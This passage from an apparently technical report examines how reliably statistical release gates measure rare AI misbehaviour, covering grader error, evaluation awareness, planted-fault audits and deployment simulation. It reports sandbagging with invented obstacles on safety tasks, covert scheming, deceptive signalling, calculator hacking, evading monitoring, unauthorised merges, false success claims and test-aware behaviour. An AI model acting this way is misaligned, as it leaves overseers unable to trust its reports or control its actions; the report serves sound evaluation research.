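At a specificity of 99.9%, the gate with 1,184 trials again has tolerable error rates, with a miss rate of about 5% and a false-alarm rate of about 15%. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that a grader's specificity is at least 99.9%, evaluators need to test it on about 3,000 acceptable transcripts and find no false flags. If it flags one, they need about 4,700.

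The grader needs a true specificity above 99.9% to have a good chance of passing such a check. With a true specificity of 99.95%, it would grade 3,000 transcripts without a false flag only 22% of the time. Estimating a false-flag rate of 0.1% to within half its value (0.05% to 0.15%) takes about 15,000 transcripts. These figures assume that the transcripts are independent.

If misbehaviour is already known to be rare, reviewers can estimate the grader's false-flag rate by reading only the transcripts it flagged. They count the false flags and divide by the total number of transcripts, which is very close to the number of acceptable ones.

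### Human review of every flag

Reviewing only the flagged transcripts also works for the test itself. In 10,000 trials of the acceptable model, the grader raises about 127 flags. Perfect reviewers would confirm 27 and dismiss 100, which lowers the measured rate from 1.27% to 0.27%. The gate with 1,184 trials would again have a low false-alarm rate, about 4%, and the reviewers would read only 15 to 22 transcripts on average.

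Reviewers who read only flagged transcripts can't find the failures the grader missed. If the grader's sensitivity is 90%, the gate's chance of passing the unacceptable model rises from 5% to about 9%. At 50% sensitivity the chance is about 62%, and at 20% it is about 99%.

A sensitivity of 20% is realistic for some graders. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a grader of customer-transaction agents in live use caught only about a fifth of failure patterns. The grader reported no failures in the main batch, and the paper concludes that a reported rate of zero can't bound the true rate without independent human labels. If the developer has used such labels to measure the grader's sensitivity (Se), the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials with no flags is 3/(n × Se), an adjusted form of the rule of three. For 1,184 trials, the limit is 0.28% at 90% sensitivity and 1.27% at 20%.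 The one-in-five figure is only a rough guide to Se because it counts failure patterns rather than individual conversation turns.

Measuring a grader's sensitivity requires a set of real failures, and 3,000 random trials of the acceptable model would contain only about nine. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts is no quicker. In 10,000 trials of the unacceptable model, the grader with 90% sensitivity misses about ten failures, and a reviewer who read 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts would have about a 74% chance of finding none of them.

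A developer can estimate a grader's sensitivity by testing it on failures from models known to have the fault. If the grader catches 90 of 100, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 82% to 95%. This estimate will be too high if these failures are more obvious than those of the model under test, or if the grader relies on signs of intent that no longer appear in the new model's written reasoning.

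These methods also treat the human verdict as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. That can be a strong assumption for deception, because reasonable people may disagree about whether a vague status report is a lie.

### The boundary score

Gupta and colleagues measured how much a cut-off can matter by rescoring the same answers under different rules. In one set, GPT-4o mini had scored answers from a model trained on a dataset of legal questions, rating their alignment from 0 to 100. The model's failure rate was 26.87% when only scores below 30 counted as misaligned, but 42.00% when a score of exactly 30 also counted, because about 15% of the answers scored exactly 30. A reader told only that the cut-off was 30 would not know which rate to expect.

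The problem arises because language models tend to give round scores. Gupta and colleagues recommend averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader assigns to each. An answer that might get 20, 30 or 40 then gets something like 31.6, and almost no answer lands exactly on the boundary. The model's failure rate with this method was 32.71% under both boundary rules, though moving the cut-off to 35 could still change it.

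Some newer models can't be used this way because their providers don't release the probabilities. Domingues and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra as a grader for this reason and used two older models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini.

The choice of grader also affected the measured rate of misaligned answers. For a model trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences, GPT-4o mini rated 3.72% of answers as misaligned and GPT-5 mini rated 8.02%, using the same cut-off. When answers scoring exactly at the cut-off were included, the rates were 9.62% and 12.87%. If those answers are excluded, a developer with a 5% limit could pass or stop this model by choosing the grader, which is one reason to select the grader before testing.

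### Verdicts that change on a second reading

The same grader can also give different verdicts on the same text. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the grader's most common verdict on that task. On about three in ten tasks the verdict never changed, but on one reasoning task 56% of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts differed from its most common one.

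A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time, and a majority vote of 11 matched it about 95% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero reduced verdict reversals to 2.8% for one grader and 7.9% for the other. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

These rates probably overstate the problem for a misbehaviour test. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were close in quality and shuffled their order between trials, so some reversals may come from the graders favouring whichever answer appeared first. Both graders were small, older OpenAI models. Deciding whether an agent deleted a file without permission should be easier than choosing between two similar answers, but deciding whether its report was misleading may not be.

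A grader's sensitivity and specificity already include random reversals, so no separate correction is needed. Random reversals matter because repeated grading can reduce them. If each reading of an acceptable transcript had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a majority vote of three readings would cut the false-flag rate to 0.03%. If the grader instead misread the same 1% of transcripts every time, voting would not change the rate. Yagubyan's results suggest a mixture of the two kinds of error, with repeats helping most on borderline cases.

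### Absolute limits and comparisons

Comparisons between models are more robust to these errors, for a reason visible in the equation for the measured rate. If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on two models, the difference between their measured rates is

(Se + Sp − 1) × (θ₁ − θ₂).

The false flags cancel out when two models are compared. The example grader shrinks a true difference of 0.7 percentage points to 0.62, but the worse model still has the higher expected rate, as it would with any grader that is better than guessing.

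Africa and Mani studied whether consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts, makes models with emergent misalignment better or worse. To test how much the result depended on the cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned, they applied five cut-offs, from 20 to 40, to about 509,000 scored answers. At every cut-off, misalignment fell in at least 96% of the 75 training runs, but the average fall grew from 1.6 percentage points at a cut-off of 20 to 6.7 at 40. A rule requiring an average fall of five percentage points would have been met at 40 but not at 20.

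The falls were the same at 25 as at 30, and the same at 35 as at 40, which suggests that this grader also gave mostly round scores. The direction was clearer in these runs than in the paper's main analysis, where misalignment fell in only 72% of the 160 runs.

Domingues and colleagues found that rankings were similarly stable. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and scored how far each model's misbehaviour rose towards the maximum possible. In each of 15 combinations of cut-offs for coherence and alignment, at most two neighbouring models swapped places from the original order (rank correlation of at least 0.976). The two graders also ranked all eight models in the same order.

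The graders achieved this even though their individual verdicts on some behaviours were mediocre. Domingues and colleagues compared the verdicts with one person's labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On deception, Llama scored 0.44 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.36. Each averaged about 0.6 across all eight behaviours. The two graders agreed more with each other (0.80), so they may share some mistakes. If they do, their identical rankings are weaker evidence than two independent rankings would be. However, the human-labelled sample contained a disproportionate share of difficult cases.

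The eight models' scores also ranged widely, from 0.001 to 0.565. Every swap involved the four models in the middle, which scored between 0.197 and 0.236. When a developer compares a new model with its predecessor, the gap will often be closer to the small differences among those four. Across cut-offs, scores varied by 3% to 12% of their average for seven of the models, but by 63% for the lowest-scoring model. Domingues and colleagues reasonably disregard the 63% because that model's score was almost zero, but a gate for rare misbehaviour has to work with rates close to zero.

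A comparison can also go wrong if the grader's error rates differ between the two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one calibration set for several models relies on the grader having the same error rates on each. Suppose two models both misbehave in 0.3% of trials, but the newer one writes longer transcripts, and the grader's specificity is 98.5% on those and 99% on the older model's. The grader would flag 1.77% of the newer model's trials and 1.27% of the older one's, making the newer model appear about 40% worse. Even when the error rates are equal, false flags add noise. Telling a 1% failure rate from 0.5% takes about 10,200 trials per model with the example grader, compared with 3,679 with a perfect one.

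Gupta and colleagues advise treating scores for emergent misalignment as relative measures, not absolute guarantees of safety. For a gate that requires a new model to be no worse than its predecessor, that means running the same grader with the same cut-off on both models and having people check a sample of its verdicts on each. An absolute limit of 1% requires more, because the better of the two models may still exceed it. The developer has to check the flagged outputs by hand, then divide the rate of confirmed failures by the grader's sensitivity, measured on failures like those the new model would produce.

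## Whether the measured rate predicts behaviour in use

With enough independent trials and a well-checked grader, a developer can accurately measure how often a model misbehaves in a test. In use, the model will face different prompts, tools and pressures, and its failure rate may be several times higher or lower than in the test.

### The same model under different conditions

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) treats deployed behaviour as a function of the model's weights, its scaffolding (system prompt, memory, tools and interface) and its context (users, their tasks and human oversight). The paper describes two hypothetical medical assistants built on the same model. One forwards a question about a drug interaction to the model and returns its first answer. The other makes the model ask about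 the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone can't show which assistant is safer.

The effect of scaffolding also differs between models. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran three frontier models in four scaffolds, and coders scored the 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold each came from. An instruction to help users check the answer raised one model's score on that behaviour to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. A developer therefore can't assume that a scaffold will improve its next model as much as it improved the last one.

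Small changes of wording can affect misconduct too. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, describes an OpenAI experiment on that model. Researchers had noticed that during safety research Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They wrote matched coding tasks and presented them as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. Because the tasks matched, a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the gap. Marcus Williams of OpenAI suggested that the model finds such tasks dubious but does not want to refuse openly. A release gate that used only the capabilities framing would have missed this underperformance.

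*Fig* (2026) describes an automated system that alters multi-player games to bring out a chosen behaviour. In a five-round game where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot, the tested model attempted deceptive signalling in 2 of 12 episodes. It did so in 8 of 12 episodes of an altered version, in which the other players raised their contributions after the model made two high ones. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time, and the example a paper chooses is likely to be a striking one. The average across 57 scenarios is better evidence, and it shows that the altered games raised the rate of attempts by 10.9 percentage points, with an interval from 4.2 to 18.1.

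Elicitation means the prompts, tools, pressure and search that testers use to bring a behaviour out. A change in elicitation could decide the result of the hypothetical gate, which runs 1,184 trials, allows six failures, and has to separate an acceptable failure rate of 0.3% from an unacceptable rate of 1%. If the test scenarios triple the failure rate compared with ordinary use, an acceptable model fails in 0.9% of trials and the gate stops it about 91% of the time. If they cut the rate to a third, an unacceptable model fails in 0.33% of trials and the gate passes it about 89% of the time. A developer who knew the factor could adjust the failure limit to compensate, but finding it requires testing the scenarios on models whose faults or behaviour in use the developer already knows.

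### How well a procedure separates faulty models from sound ones

Kaur describes any testing procedure by the probability q₁ that it brings out the misbehaviour in a model that has the fault, and the probability q₀ that it does so in an acceptable model. If a gate runs the procedure once and blocks the model if the misbehaviour appears, its miss rate is 1 − q₁ and its false-alarm rate is q₀.

A clean run multiplies the odds that the model is faulty by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Kaur measures the strength of this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds:

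κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|.

By contrast, a finding multiplies the odds by q₁/q₀. The table compares one trial of the invented gate with three audits. The table's second and third rows are Kaur's illustrations, and the last is invented.

| Procedure | q₁ | q₀ | A clean run divides the odds of a fault by | A finding multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial of the invented gate | 1% | 0.3% | 1.007 | 3.3 |
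| Discriminating audit | 90% | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| Audit that provokes almost any model | 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| Gentle audit | 30% | 1% | 1.4 | 30 |

One clean run of the discriminating audit provides 3.17 bits of evidence. A clean trial of the invented gate provides about 0.01 bits, so it takes about 312 clean trials to match one clean audit run. When the two failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Kaur estimates that it takes roughly 4,400. A developer who wants stronger evidence about rare misbehaviour may therefore gain more from a more discriminating procedure than from adding prompts.

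The audit that provokes almost any model finds as many faults in faulty models as the better audit does, but it is of little use to a release gate. Five clean runs of it provide a total of 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one clean run of the better audit, and an acceptable model would pass all five only about once in 13,000 attempts. Reports of adversarial testing usually give an attack success rate, which resembles q₁ and gives no information about q₀. The gentle audit misses most faulty models, but a finding from it is strong grounds for stopping a release.

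The probability q₀ is harder to estimate than q₁ because the developer needs models that it knows to be acceptable. An earlier model with a long, well-monitored record in use could serve. If the developer can only put an upper limit on q₀, the formula still gives a cautious lower limit on the evidence from a clean run. To estimate q₁, the developer needs a positive control, a model known to have the fault.

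### Models with planted faults

Researchers usually make positive controls by training a fault into a model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model (*AuditBench*, 2026). Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, encouraging emotional attachment or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained each model, by one of two methods, not to admit to it.

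Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as investigator, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An attempt succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model wrote many varied passages for the tested model to continue as plain text.

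Success depended heavily on how the model had acquired the fault. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for models that had learned the fault from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% for models that had learned it from examples and had the stronger training. On the second group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

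Some tools made the investigator worse. With summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, the automated audit tool, its success rate fell to 30.9%. In runs where it read the summaries, it questioned the target model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because models falsely confessed to faults. At a release gate, such confessions could block the release of an acceptable model.

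An average detection rate also hides faults that a procedure rarely finds. The investigator found one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 15 of 16 with the best tools. If every fault had a 35.5% chance of detection, ten independent audits would all miss a given fault about 1% of the time. If the chance were 1 in 16, they would all miss it about 52% of the time, so finding a different audit that works is better than repeating the same one.

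All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted fault, so the benchmark provides estimates of q₁ but not of q₀. The investigator would also have offered ten guesses about a sound model, and a release team would have had to follow them up. If the rate of false findings were 5%, a clean audit would divide the odds of a fault by about 1.2 at the 22.2% detection rate, and by about 2 at 51.3%.

People have done better in at least one such exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, exploiting flaws in its reward, without knowing beforehand what was wrong with the model. In another exercise, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

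A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Narrow training on a single behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a fault that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out. Researchers also check that the planted behaviour appears often enough to study, but a natural fault may appear only under an unusual combination of tools, permissions and obstacles.

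A planted fault may also be harder to find than one that arises unintentionally, since Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning. Nobody had taught GPT-4o to hide its sycophancy in April 2025, and users noticed it within days. A developer's staff also know what data went into a model and what its predecessors did wrong, while the investigator knew neither. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that nobody knows which kind of planted fault best resembles those of future models, and they recommend testing audit tools against many kinds. A developer that follows this advice will get a range of values for q₁ and should probably base its gate on the low end.

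### When the model recognises the test

Kaur notes that a positive control's detection rate would also overstate how well the procedure works on the candidate if the candidate recognises the audit and the control does not. Running more scenarios may not help. If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, a thousand clean scenarios mostly confirm that policy and provide little evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect one.

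Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a measured failure rate too low or too high. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because somebody is watching, or badly because it has noticed that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Several experiments found the first effect. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that training against scheming had cut the rate of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model. Greater awareness of the tests may explain part of the fall. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) recounts that misbehaviour reliably increased when the researchers removed that awareness from the models' reasoning. Ivanov quotes a similar result from an Anthropic system card. In the automated audit, suppressing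 one internal representation of being tested moderately increased misbehaviour, to a rate above the ordinary rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5.

OpenAI later found the opposite effect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings during long agent tasks in a test with how they made comparable decisions in real use. Every model did worse in the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and the real cases came from anonymised Codex records. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

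A model's success seems to have depended more on what it thought the test was measuring than on whether it noticed the test. The overall success rate was 46.1%. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their materials. The lower rate makes sense, because a model that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction will think it should ignore the warning.

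Those figures could reflect some other difference between the runs, so Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Naming the correct objective and naming a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

A fixed limit on this test would tend to cause false alarms. OpenAI notes that models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in production. The scores were therefore still useful for ranking, but the gap was largest in models that most often stated a wrong objective. A new model could rank below its predecessor because it misread the test more often, even if it respected real warnings just as well. The evidence covers six models from one developer, and the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

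Models sometimes reason about grading or oversight in ways unrelated to their task, which OpenAI calls metagaming. Metagaming can hide a trend as well as shift a measured rate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested how far models from different stages of one training run would go to please a grader. The later model looked less inclined to do so than expected, although it searched for the grader's files more often. The paper's most likely explanation is that the later model was metagaming. In the clearest cases, it weighed the grader's stated wishes against what it thought the test was really for, then acted against those wishes.

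Developers can't reliably measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often the model mentions it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two Claude models. When testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

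If evaluators correct the measured rate by discarding the trials in which a model voices suspicion, they change the sample. OpenAI says that models notice obstacles that seem designed to provoke them, so the remaining trials would probably contain milder temptations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Whether that was too cautious depends on the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which a reasoning model's statement that it was being tested had little effect on what it did.

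GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card, which thezvi reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Testing on real conversations

Tests can also mislead because their prompts differ from those that users write. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a standard measure of word overlap, the average similarity was 0.18 within the benchmarks and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. Most of the real queries were ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. But passing every prompt in one set doesn't limit the failure rate on another unless the two are related in some way.

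Williams and colleagues dealt with both problems using a method they call deployment simulation, which tests new models on conversations that people have already had with older ones. They choose user messages at random from recent conversations, delete everything after each chosen message, and have the new model write the next reply. For example, if someone spent six messages planning a trip with GPT-5.2 and then asked which museums open on Mondays, GPT-5.4 would receive those six messages and the question, and write its own answer.

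An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. Automated graders then measure the share of replies that show each kind already on the list, and that share is the forecast for real use. After the release, the same graders score a sample of the new model's real replies.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and Williams and colleagues removed identifying details. They tracked 20 categories, 11 of which concerned disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, extremism and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine included lying about tools, fabricating facts and claiming to have finished work the model had not done.

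Simulated conversations based on real ones were much harder to recognise as tests than conventional tests were. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Metagaming occurred in 62% to 76% of runs of the alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. The rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations on these two measures and on a third, stated awareness of an alignment test.

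### The registered forecasts

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 before looking at how it behaved in use:

1. The simulation would forecast failure rates better than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2.
2. It would also do better than forecasts from Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test built from real prompts that had provoked earlier models.
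3. No new kind of misalignment would appear in ChatGPT at or above a rate of about 0.003% of replies.

They scored the first two by the negative log-likelihood. For a forecast p and K failures in N real replies, this is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

A lower score means the forecast gave the observed number of failures a higher probability. The scores were averaged over the categories and used to calculate how often a difference at least as favourable to the simulation would arise if neither forecast were better.

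The forecasts went through three versions. Williams and colleagues registered the first on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. While analysing the results, they found two errors that had both favoured the simulation. One was a programming mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts. The other was a miscopied figure that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 268.

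| Version of the forecasts | p-value against the old model's rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation was never significantly more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4's rates would match GPT-5.2's. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, which a few categories dominate, was no better. GPT-5.2 had lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207. For fabricated facts, the simulation forecast 127 and the real figure was 322, so GPT-5.2's rate of 268 was much closer.

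The corrected result against Challenging Prompts just meets the usual 5% standard. Williams and colleagues say that it should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before the release did not meet the standard. The rival forecasts were fairly weak, since each came from a line fitted to results from only three earlier models.

The study's best-known result concerns content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between one model and the next. The simulation correctly forecast whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 such cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six cases Challenging Prompts got wrong were for extremism, where its score was zero for both models, so it forecast no change. Without those three, the gap narrows to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. A developer also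 can't know before release which categories will change by a factor of 1.5 or more. Across all 27 comparisons, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

Most of the forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some categories are hundreds of times as common as others, so almost any forecast that ranked the common ones above the rare ones would have a high correlation.

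The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the rate roughly tripled when the simulation had forecast a large fall. A gate with a limit between 1.7 and 35.2 would have passed GPT-5.4, which would then have exceeded that limit in use.

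To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining gap from its real failure rate had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that its software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's and has since fixed this, but the GPT-5.4 forecasts don't test the fix.

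The third hypothesis held, in that the audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The 0.003% limit assumes that the audit notices every new kind that appears ten times, but there is little evidence for this. In a simulation of the GPT-5.1 release, the audit would have found calculator hacking, which was new with that model. However, this was one relatively common behaviour, and Williams and colleagues ran the audit in retrospect.

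### What old conversations leave out

People make some requests only once a model can fulfil them, so past conversations don't include those requests. If a new model is the first that can send payments, past conversations can't be used to estimate how often it will pay the wrong person, however many are sampled. New tools, changes in who uses the product and the time of year can also shift the mix of requests. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the forecasts would remain accurate after a sudden change in what models can do.

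An evaluation also cannot reliably detect failures much rarer than its detection limit, even if its conversations are typical of use. Williams and colleagues propose sampling more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the oversampling. The developer must first know which conversations those are, and the records may contain none for a failure that depends on a new ability.

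Agents are harder to test because their behaviour also depends on files, services and other things outside the conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own staff. At first, when GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated sessions, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. A later model may notice inconsistencies that GPT-5.4 missed.

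Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried making forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. An outsider could use such forecasts to notice a large change, but they are too rough for a gate that has to distinguish a rate of 0.3% from one of 1%.

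### Checking the forecast after release

Once a model is in use, its developer can compare the forecast with what happened. Williams and colleagues check whether the list missed any important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast rates were. By repeating this for every release, the developer can build a record of errors and work out how much margin its gate needs. In the invented gate, the unacceptable rate is 3.3 times the acceptable one, so a typical error of a factor of 1.75 would leave some room between them, but a factor of five would not.

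The developer has to choose the period for this comparison beforehand. For GPT-5.4, it ran from 7 to 21 days after release. In the earlier models, the rate in a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, so a developer who chose the week afterwards could make many forecasts look good. Using the same graders before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but a grader that misses a behaviour both times will make a bad forecast look accurate.

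Use inside the company can provide an earlier check. In July 2026, OpenAI described how a model for long tasks had failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring. When it then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Replaying known failures is a fair way to test the repair, but it provides weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

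Outsiders can also check some claims. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success, each in about 2% of sessions. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. If a developer's gate had measured a rate of 0.3% for the same conduct, these figures would suggest that its tests understated the rate about sevenfold. The developer would first have to convert both rates to the same unit, because one session can contain many tasks.

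The record accumulates slowly if the developer counts whole releases. If a gate has passed ten models and all ten were acceptable in use, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad models among those it passes is still about 26%. Forecasts for separate categories provide more data, although errors within one release often share a cause. Williams and colleagues had 60 such forecasts from three releases.

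Except for internal use, these checks cover only models that passed the gate, so a developer has to estimate false alarms largely from models it already knows to be sound.

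## Combining many tests and many candidate models

A release gate usually tests for many kinds of misbehaviour, and a developer often has several versions of a model to choose from. Each extra test adds a chance of stopping a good model by accident. A bad model is also more likely to get through when there are more candidates.

### When every behaviour must pass

The hypothetical gate with 1,312 trials and seven allowed failures has two error rates, each about 5%. Suppose the developer runs a test like this for each of 20 behaviours, such as lying about tools or bypassing permission checks, and releases the model only if it passes all of them. If the results are independent, a model that is acceptable on every behaviour has a 0.95^20, or 36%, chance of being released and a 64% chance of being blocked.

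Adding tests doesn't make the gate more likely to miss an unacceptable model. A model with a 1% failure rate on just one behaviour is unacceptable, and it passes the test for that behaviour only 5% of the time. Because it must pass every test, the other 19 can only lower its chance of release. It passes the whole gate about 2% of the time if it misbehaves at a rate of 0.3% on each of the other behaviours, and 5% of the time if it never misbehaves on them.

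*Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) proved the general result for products that must meet several standards, such as upholstery fabric, which had nine, from breaking strength to flammability. If each test passes a fabric that fails its standard at most 5% of the time, a gate that requires every test to pass will accept a fabric that fails one or more standards at most 5% of the time, even if the tests are correlated. Statisticians call this kind of gate an intersection-union test, and it needs no correction for the number of tests. The substandard fabric most likely to be accepted barely misses one standard and far exceeds the rest.

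Drug regulators use the same logic when a medicine must improve two features of a disease. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of a trial with an 80% chance of showing each of two independent effects, which leaves only a 64% chance of showing both. It recommends a larger trial rather than a looser standard for each effect. The same reasoning applies to a release gate. If a developer let each of two independent tests miss 22% of bad models, a model that was bad on both behaviours would pass only 5% of the time, but a model that was bad on just one could pass up to 22% of the time.

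A correction is needed when the developer presumes the model is safe and lets any statistically significant alarm block the release. If a gate uses 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 may raise a false alarm only 0.25% of the time. As *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains, this keeps the gate's overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5% even if the tests aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

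The correction reduces power. With 1,312 trials per behaviour, the developer would have to allow ten failures instead of seven, and the chance of missing a single bad behaviour would rise from 5% to about 24%. Restoring the 5% rate would take about 2,300 trials per behaviour, with up to 15 failures allowed, or 46,000 trials in total instead of 26,000. Clinical trials also need larger samples when they test more outcomes, but the increase is smaller. *Clinical research and methodology* (2024) estimates that a trial that can succeed on any of five outcomes needs about 20% more patients than one with two.

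The corrected and uncorrected gates both release only models that pass all 20 tests. They differ in which error the developer holds at 5%.

Researchers often use a milder correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those they report. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used it to compare a model trained on examples of beneficial conduct with a baseline. The trained model did better on 44 of 53 alignment evaluations. After correction, 30 improvements and three declines were significant.

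That is a sensible way to summarise research, but at a release gate it makes a model with many real improvements more likely to get a false alarm on something that has not changed. The procedure requires weaker evidence for each difference as it finds more real ones. At the usual 5% setting, 33 significant results out of 53 put the threshold at about 3%, compared with about 0.1% under Bonferroni.

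### Passing most of the tests

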